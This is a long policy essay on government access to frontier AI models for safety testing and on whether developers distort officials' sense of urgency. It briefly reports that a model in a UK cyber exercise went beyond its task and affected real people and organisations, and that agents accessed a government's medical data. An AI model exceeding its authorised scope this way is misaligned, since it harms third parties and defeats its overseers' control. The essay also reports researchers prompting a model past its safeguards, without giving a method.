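In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. The institute that became UK AISI opened that November and, by its own account, had begun pre-release testing of models by February 2024. It still has no legal power to demand access to a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill and that changing this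 would take legislation.

The companies get something in return. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, which a developer would presumably rather hear about from British officials than from a criminal. The institute's published work and the companies' own statements give some idea of how early and how deep its access has been:

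| Model | Results published | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | November 2024 | Before release, jointly with the US institute |
| OpenAI's o1 | December 2024 | Before release, jointly with the US institute |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | A pre-release snapshot |
| Claude Mythos 5 | August 2026 | Cyber safeguards disabled |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | None before release | Withheld |
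| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Cyber safeguards disabled; timing unclear |

A snapshot is a copy of a model saved at one point in its development, so the version that goes on sale may behave differently. For some questions, testing a model with its safeguards disabled matters more than testing it early.

Testing without safeguards is also riskier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as it usually did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI reported the behaviour in August, so the developer was learning about its model from a foreign government. Anthropic published its own investigation in October. UK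 AISI no longer allows internet access in such tests.

The institute can also track progress by testing successive models. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. Over a year, the first estimate implies almost a threefold increase and the second almost a sixfold one, a difference that would matter to a ministry planning its cyber defences. But the trend includes only models that developers supplied or released, so the institute's estimate will lag if the most capable model is one that a company has kept internal.

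### Washington asks to go first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. The decision worried people in the British government and at the institute (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

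METR, a private American non-profit, examined the model, which the British government could not do. METR had access for ten business days and could read the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let it interview a member of staff.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, which the company put on general sale that day with stricter safeguards. The British institute's testers could presumably still use Fable 5.1 as customers. They would have learned what an ordinary user could do with it, but the safeguards would have blocked many of the hacking tasks they most wanted to run.

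On 24 September, Politico reported that ONCD, the White House cyber office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. But Anthropic had written in its launch announcement that only US organisations had Mythos 5.1 and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

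Officials on both sides of the Atlantic have described the request, so there is little doubt that ONCD made it. The request may also explain why Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, as the announcement suggests, but this is less certain.

A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The second claim is hard to reconcile with events in April, when UK AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview within two weeks of the launch, while CISA still couldn't use the model. The NSA may have reviewed the model before UK AISI did, but if so, the review had not reached everyone who needed it.

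The official's first point is more reasonable. A model that finds flaws in widely used software gives whoever has it first a chance to repair them, and every additional tester raises the risk that the model or its findings will leak. However, British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so a delay that protects American systems leaves British ones exposed for longer.

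How much the delay matters depends on the schedule. Suppose Birch, the hypothetical developer, gives its hidden model to US agencies on 2 August and to trusted partners on 1 September. If the British have to wait for the full 30-day American review, they start testing on the day the partners get the model. An assessment that took 22 days, as CAISI's study of GLM-5.2 did, would finish on 23 September. That might be before the public release, but it would be too late to influence what the partners received.

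Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three on 22 September, so British officials already knew they existed when the story broke. UK AISI also published its tests of GPT-6 Astra, another released model, on 28 September. The request threatened the institute's early and deep access to models, which it can't get as a customer.

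### The reversal

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Trump's representatives, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters.

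Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The wait was 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. According to the Telegraph, companies may now share their models with Britain again, but they still don't have to.

At least one of them has cooperated since. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which would have required OpenAI's help. Both models broke into Zero Energy, a new simulated company network. Unlike in the institute's earlier simulation, the designers had not planted a route for an attacker. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and it isn't clear whether the British institute had access to it before then.

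Britain's planned legislation would not make this access more secure. According to Butcher, Narayan was about to announce amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would tighten the rules on how companies that run critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. Officials would hear more about attacks on power companies, for example, but the amendments would not require developers to show them models.

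### What the EU could demand about Mythos

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a provider that refuses. These powers apply only to models that fall within the Act, which mostly means models on the EU market.

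The EU AI Office could not compel Anthropic to share information about Mythos Preview when the company announced the model on 7 April 2026, because the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. In April, European officials could read the published system card and, soon afterwards, test results from UK AISI, which had tested the model despite having no legal powers. Anthropic may have told the AI Office more in private, as it told several US agencies.

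Even now, the AI Office might struggle to apply the Act to a launch like that one, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners. Under the Act, supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of business counts as making it available there, even if the supplier charges nothing. The AI Office would have had a good argument that the Act applied if a partner had used Mythos Preview in Frankfurt, but a much weaker one if Anthropic had limited the model to partners working in the United States.

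Mythos 5.1 is an easier case because it has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, the version on general sale. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in Europe, the AI Office can ask about that model, including how it behaves with weaker safeguards. To avoid such questions, a developer would have to keep both versions out of Europe and give up the revenue.

European law has less force when the US government is the obstacle. The Commission's most serious threat is to keep a model off the European market, and in June the US government had already done that. But a legal duty could have helped in September, when Anthropic could leave UK AISI out without breaking any law. If the Commission made a binding demand and ONCD asked the company to wait, the company would risk a large fine by waiting. It might still side with the US government, but ONCD would need much more than a voluntary request to persuade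 it.

### Australia, Japan and Norway

Ten other countries have set up bodies like UK AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Most of their published arrangements concern testing methods more than access to models. Australia's AI Safety Institute, for instance, agreed with UK AISI in May 2026 to work together on good evaluation practice and share research findings. Britain has also announced partnerships with Canada, France and Germany.

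To find out sooner that OpenAI's agents had accessed its government's medical data, Australia would have needed better monitoring of its own systems or a law requiring OpenAI to report the incident promptly. Shared methods would not have helped with this.

Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's institute in October 2025. But the institute didn't need Z.ai's cooperation to test GLM-5.3, because Z.ai had published the model's weights.

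A country with fewer resources can instead study the documents developers publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a centre at the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are, without testing the models.

Reading the documents this way takes little effort and can reveal omissions. If a developer reported a test in four system cards and left it out of the fifth, a careful reader would know to ask why. But developers normally publish these cards when they launch a model, so the reader's questions come too late to affect the launch. A model that never launches may never have a card.

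### China

China's government oversees leading developers at home but has to judge American ones from outside. Under 2023 rules, a company that wants to offer generative AI to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Regulators can also ask where the training data came from and how the system works.

Like American state laws, these Chinese rules don't cover a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public. But officials have other ways to find out about such models. A 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou could hardly refuse to answer officials' questions.

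Chinese officials have no such power over OpenAI or Anthropic. Apart from what their spies can steal, they rely on the companies' publications, whatever access they can get to released products, and evidence about chips and data centres. Even if China has copied American models on the scale the White House alleges, querying a released model millions of times shows how that model answers but reveals little about its unreleased successor.

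The US government knows more about China's released models than China knows about America's, because the leading Chinese developers publish their weights and the leading American models are closed. But having those weights doesn't help American officials learn about China's unreleased models, so they also have to guess about those.

Barnett explains why two rival states would find it hard to settle such doubts even if both wanted to. Smuggled chips may leave no trace in financial or supply-chain records. Military data centres may hold AI chips, and few governments would let a rival inspect them or a classified research programme. A state with no secret programme would therefore struggle to prove that it had none. Researchers are perhaps easier to track than chips. Relatively few can advance the frontier, so outsiders might notice if a government recruited many of the best into a secret project.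 This signal would weaken as AI systems took over more of the research.

Most US allies know little more than China does about a model like Birch's, which the company uses only internally. They may learn more from US intelligence, but only if it knows about the model and chooses to tell them.

### What each option would reveal about a hidden model

Suppose Birch's researchers have been using a model since January, and Birch plans to release it in September. A government outside the United States wants to know about the model in March.

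| Option | What has to be true | What officials could know in March |
|---|---|---|
| A national testing body | Birch offers the internal model, and Washington doesn't object | What the model can do, or nothing at all |
| Market-access law | The law covers internal use, or Birch already sells a version of the model | That a large model exists, and more if officials know what to ask |
| Pooled evaluation | An ally has tested the model and may share the results | Whatever the ally passes on |
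| Open-weight models | Open models are not far behind closed ones | Roughly what the best released models could do some months earlier |
| A domestic developer | It is about as advanced as Birch | What Birch could plausibly have built |

A testing body could learn the most about the model, but Birch has no particular reason to approach one in March, when even US agencies wouldn't expect the model until August. Market-access law is more likely to produce at least a notification that the model exists. The two options work better together, because testers would know from the notification which model to ask for, and a government with no testers could do little with a right to inspect.

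Pooled evaluation has a good record. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to share access to models and tested several together, some before release. Pooling spreads the cost, and a developer would find it harder to refuse ten governments than one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that several national institutes already use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, so an institute that got access to Birch's model could easily run its allies' tests.

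Pooling is difficult because one member has most of the access. Despite the 2024 agreement, ONCD asked companies in 2026 to leave the British out. Birch may also share its model on condition that the results stay with the agency that tested it. The wider International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in 2026, has mostly worked on methods. In a 2025 exercise, its members jointly tested how AI agents dealt with fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. Such exercises improve the members' tests, but members still need access to models to run them on.

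A pool of governments without the United States would not depend on the US Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) in the same way. European countries, Japan, Canada and Australia together buy a lot of AI services, and could make testing a condition of selling to their governments. But a developer might respond by delaying its products in those countries, and the US government could still forbid the developer to share the model.

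Governments can study open-weight models without anyone's permission. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models have become more useful for judging what the closed models on sale can do. They are less useful for judging models that developers have not yet released. If Birch releases its model on 1 September and open models match it four to seven months later, officials will be able to study an equivalent between January and April, 12 to 15 months after Birch's researchers started using the original.

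A domestic developer would give a government people who know how frontier models are built, and a company that has to obey its laws. But the developer's location may not be enough. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and Britain reportedly had to regain access to its models, among others. France has Mistral, which is French-owned but trails the leading American developers. Mistral's researchers could make a more informed guess than French officials about what Birch might be able to do by now, but they have never seen Birch's model either.

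## Whether developers' information has distorted officials' sense of urgency

Officials who can't examine a hidden model still have to decide how worried to be about it. Critics of the AI industry argue that developers have in effect been making this decision for them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Officials learn about frontier AI mainly from developers.
2. Developers gain if officials feel a particular level of alarm.
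3. What developers tell officials departs from the truth in that direction.
4. Officials act on it.

If all four premises are true, officials are either more or less alarmed than they would be if they knew what the developers know. Some critics think companies inflate the danger, and others think they play it down. Each criticism requires every premise to hold in the same direction. A critic who was 80% confident of each premise, and thought the premises were independent, should be only 41% confident that all four are true.

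### Where officials say they learned about AI

In March 2025, the New York Times published Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden's White House on AI, under the headline *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Buchanan argued that officials could "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that the technology was coming soon, without having a plan for 2027 or 2028.

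Anyone can draw such a line from public test scores, so an official who reasons this way doesn't need private briefings. But the latest points on the line are models that developers have chosen to release. Buchanan also pointed out that the Pentagon had funded the development of most revolutionary technologies of the past century, but not AI. Biden's officials therefore had to ask companies for results that officials normally see when they fund the research.

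Vice President JD Vance had at least one source outside the companies. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, notes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Vance had mentioned the scenario in public. Marcus also writes that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan felt misled when Kokotajlo later moved the dates back. Marcus had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science".

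Alarm about AI is fairly common among people who have worked in government. In one survey, dozens of serving and former officials put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10% or more (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). Nearly half the respondents worked or had worked in the Defense Department. The survey is weak evidence for the first premise either way, because an official can arrive at 10% by listening to a developer, reading a critic of developers, or using a chatbot.

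The first premise is therefore strong for unreleased models, because the developer is often the only source of information about them, but much weaker for the general direction of AI. In 2025, an official could have concluded that AI was improving quickly without speaking to any company.

### Who gains from alarm

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October, Andrew Ng, who had co-founded the research team Google Brain, said that some large companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the same three chief executives of attempting regulatory capture.

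Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. His case shows that a person can hold the alarming view without having a product to protect, though it doesn't clear the companies of self-interest. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a stake in the argument, because it was giving its models away and strict rules on open models would have hurt it.

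The most prominent version of the charge came two years later, in October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder. Clark had compared people who dismiss AI's dangers to a child who hopes that the shape in a dark bedroom is only a pile of clothes, and argued that this time the creature was real. He wrote that he was both optimistic about the technology and afraid of it, and urged the public to force companies to publish data on whatever people were anxious about. Clark replied to Sacks that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation, and that the company wanted a federal standard.

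Sacks's charge doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture, which requires evidence that policy moved away from the public interest. California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed that autumn, spares smaller developers its more demanding duties, so it would be an unlikely choice for a company that wanted to burden start-ups. Compulsory disclosure of the kind Clark asked for would also make exaggeration easier to catch.

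Part of the charge still holds, though. A developer that already tests its models carefully pays less to comply with a testing law than a large rival that doesn't, so Anthropic could gain from such laws even if Clark was sincere. Officials would still have to allow for that bias, as in the cheap talk model.

OpenAI's record is harder to fit to either criticism. Altman asked senators for licensing in May 2023. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act. In August 2024, the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. It argued that such rules should be federal. The governor vetoed the bill. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred federal rules, or it may have welcomed general alarm about AI but opposed any rule that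 was about to bind it.

Companies and their leaders have also funded both sides of the same election. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a primary for Congress in June 2026 after super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns) with opposing views on AI regulation spent heavily on the race, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund the network that opposed Bores, and Anthropic had given $20 million to a group on the other side. Campaign spending shows what a donor wants, but it doesn't show that the donor has misinformed an official. Still, it's hard to argue that developers as a group want one level of alarm when they are paying for rival advertisements about it. The second premise is true only of a named company facing a particular decision.

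### Checking what Anthropic said about Mythos

Anthropic's April 2026 claims about Mythos Preview are a good test of the third premise, because they were specific and other people later measured the model. The company said Mythos was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws.

Doubts about Mythos began at once. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* thought it "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast had made an explainer about Mythos that some people found alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he answered, "I'm 50/50 on that."

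UK AISI ran the model through two simulated attacks, the 32-step company network described earlier and "Cooling Tower", which involves an industrial control system. It published the first results in April, in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and more in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Completed attacks on the company network | Completed attacks on Cooling Tower |
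|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 in the first report, 3 of 10 in May | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The first version also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could do at all before April 2025.

For several weeks, the best independent evidence made Anthropic's claims about Mythos look more exaggerated than they were. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared three successes for Mythos with two for GPT-5.5, which made the gap look trivial. But the first version of Mythos that the British tested was weaker than the one Anthropic had given its partners, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

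Mythos's lead of six successes to three is still not decisive. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, Mythos would get six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. Epoch AI's June review used more evidence, combining about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. It put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five months).

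Those benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was less sure about the other half of Anthropic's claim, which concerns finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase seems to support the claim strongly, but Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they may have found more flaws because they were looking much harder.

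Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a code library that many experts and earlier AI tools had already examined. Curl's lead developer saw "no evidence" that Mythos found problems at a more advanced level than the older tools had.

Mowshowitz takes a position between the believers and the sceptics. In *Claude Mythos #3*, he argued that Mythos was about what one would expect from a larger model at that date, and that the real change was that developers could build larger models again.

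Anthropic was right about exploitation but may have claimed more about discovery than the evidence supports. The British simulations had no human defenders, so they couldn't show whether Mythos could break into a well-defended bank, which was what the bank chiefs at the Treasury in April most needed to know. Clark had also predicted that competitors would have similar models within a few months. GPT-5.5 came close within weeks, so the company's warning on that point was, if anything, too mild.

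### Progress that outsiders underestimated

The opposite charge is that companies keep officials too calm, mostly by saying nothing. As with Birch's hidden model, this can happen even if nobody at the company intends to mislead.

The best-documented example is the speed of Anthropic's progress. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index had been rising by about 29 points a year, up from about 15. This is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

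METR published this figure on 5 November 2026, so outsiders learned it 13 months after the acceleration began. The delay doesn't prove concealment. Nobody can recognise a new trend in its first few weeks, and Anthropic gave METR access and published related figures of its own in September. But METR concluded that growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, and the public version of its report omits the specific evidence for this. Legislators therefore have to trust METR's conclusion, which rests on evidence from Anthropic.

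The report changed some well-known forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project had been revising its dates in both directions for more than a year:

- During 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms a company's best programmers slipped to 2029, and Eli Lifland's to roughly 2032, as FutureSearch, which had helped with the original forecast, recalls.
- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found measurable progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%.
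- In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a related milestone, the full automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

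METR had guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's extra speed, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. On that estimate, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, under the group's most aggressive model, that speed had a chance of under 4%. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

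These revisions partly support the charge that officials have been too calm. Lifland and colleagues name METR's study as the largest single reason for revising their forecast, so they predicted slower progress in August partly because they hadn't seen what Anthropic could see. An official who relied on independent forecasters to avoid depending on developers would have lacked the same information. But METR describes its 80% as a guess, and Lifland and colleagues, who want developers to pause, published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Krishnan could also fairly point out that the date has moved away from 2027 and back again.

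Company leaders' public predictions have held up better than their reputation suggests. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored various groups' forecasts against 18 months of events. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world affairs) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Things they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

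Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was bolder than most forecasts, but the score had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was among the few who had predicted such progress, and Marcus had dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

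An official who believed the chief executives would therefore have prepared up to a year too early, while one who trusted the superforecasters would have been years too late on some measures. Todd may have scored the executives too generously, since he founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on risks from AI, and vague public remarks leave room for interpretation. Even so, the result counts against the view that officials could correct for industry hype by assuming progress will come later than the companies predict.

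Suspicion of developers can also lead people to underestimate progress. Forecasters underestimated models' 2025 performance on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, by 20 percentage points. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, many of those who explained their reasoning had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny, but there was less concealment than they expected.

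### The export-control order of 12 June 2026

The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market is the hardest case for both kinds of critic. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was sold to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. Most of the timing below comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and from Herrera and Nolan.

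| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, having told the government several times that it was coming. The government had not objected. |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials, on a call about something else, that Amazon has found a way round the safeguards. They send him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. |
| 11–12 June | At least five other companies call senior officials. |
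| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models. |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The export-control order arrives. |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline. |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the order. Fable 5 returns the next day. |

The order barred every foreign national from using the models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

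Officials had a report from Amazon's researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. Officials regarded this as "proof" of a security threat, according to Politico's account of the calls, which IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* summarises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them that the bypass was narrow, but did not persuade them.

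Anthropic later tested the claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with what they had found. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it gave Moussouris the report. But anyone with the report could repeat the test on those eight models, so fabricating the result would have been risky.

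Sacks gave a different account for the administration, saying that a trusted partner of both sides had found the problem and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

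Anthropic then built a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the restrictions were over and said the government had spent two weeks working with the company. By Anthropic's account, testers at CAISI considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government's own experts thought well of the old safeguards, even though the weakness of those safeguards had supposedly justified the order.

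Amazon's motives are unclear. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business, so it stood to lose from the order. A warning that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than one that serves it. But Amazon also develops its own models, and Nolan adds that it may have been answering a government request rather than volunteering the warning. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about every company's frontier models, while the order covered only one company's. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* describes the five other callers only as technology executives, so outsiders can't tell whether they were rivals with something to gain.

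The fourth premise fits this case well, because officials made a drastic decision about a day after hearing from companies, apparently without time to find out whether a weaker model could do the same thing. The second premise fits badly, because Anthropic, the developer with the most information, argued for calm and failed to persuade officials. Anthropic had just filed to go public, and investors valued it at $965 billion.

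Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. In a post quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that calls its product "a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it eventually. The argument has some merit, since an administration official told Axios that other models weren't a threat because they didn't reach the level of Mythos. Officials therefore seem to have judged Amazon's report by the model's reputation rather than by how much the bypass added to what a criminal could already get from Haiku.

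If so, Anthropic's statements in April distorted a decision in June, even though most of them were true. A company that alarms officials about a model can't control how they respond.

Officials could reply that one successful bypass suggests there are others, and that only Fable 5's safeguards kept Mythos 5 from the public. They had a day to decide and chose a reversible measure, which they lifted 18 days later. This is a reasonable defence of asking Anthropic to pause, but a weaker one of setting a 90-minute deadline without telling the company what the threat was. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* points out, so outsiders can't check whether officials had better evidence than Amazon's report.

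The order may also have changed what developers will tell the government in future. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage companies from being open about their models. Before June, a developer might have expected a frank warning to win it friends in Washington, but the order showed that such a warning could instead do the developer serious harm.

### Other reasons for urgency

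Amazon's call may have triggered the order without being its main cause. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, but Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, and Anthropic cut off its access when asked.

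Semafor reported that US officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though it couldn't establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. Whether or not the intelligence was reliable, it didn't come from the developer.

That summer, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also issued a joint warning about AI and cyberattacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote. Britain's testers had measured the leading models themselves by then, so at least one member wasn't simply repeating what companies had told it.

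Personal and political history probably also mattered. Several officials and advisers around the president had been fighting Anthropic for months over its Pentagon contract, and Sacks had publicly accused it of fear-mongering. The administration's best-known AI adviser thought Anthropic exaggerated the dangers of AI, yet the administration acted drastically on a danger that Anthropic said was minor. Hostility to the company would explain both positions. So would a sincere belief that the company's general warnings were overdone but this model was different, which is close to what Sacks had said about Mythos in April.

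Publicly available AI products can alarm people who have never been briefed by a developer. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that he had used a Claude model weaker than Fable to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. Voters may also put pressure on officials. In a 2026 Pew survey, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly.

Rivalry with China can make officials want to keep powerful models away from foreigners, as in June, but it can also make them reluctant to slow American companies down. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that under both Biden and Trump the US government has acted as "chief enabler" of a race to AGI, while using the prospect of AGI as an excuse to do little about harms from the AI people already use.

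This complaint differs from the four-premise argument because it concerns which problems officials treat as urgent, not how much urgency they feel. An official could accurately estimate when very capable AI will arrive and still neglect a benefits system that is wrongly cutting people off today. Developers who talk mostly about the future may encourage this neglect, but so does the fear of losing to China, which politicians needed little prompting from companies to feel.

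### Records that would show distortion

Historians could settle much of this if they had the right documents. Each premise calls for a different kind.

| Premise | Records needed | What would support the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Officials learn mainly from developers | Calendars, and the sources cited in internal assessments | Most of the important facts came from companies |
| Developers gain from a level of alarm | Lobbying plans, bids for contracts, budgets | The company expected to profit from the particular decision |
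| What they say departs from the truth | Briefing notes, the company's own estimates from the same week, later test results | Repeated gaps in the profitable direction |
| Officials act on it | Drafts of the decision before and after the briefing | The plan changed, and no other new information had arrived |

A good way to start testing the third premise would be to compare briefing notes with later measurements. Suppose Birch's briefings over two years contained 20 checkable predictions, and 15 turned out to be too dramatic. If Birch were equally likely to err in either direction, and the predictions were independent, 15 or more would be too dramatic only about 2% of the time. So Birch's predictions probably tend to be too dramatic.

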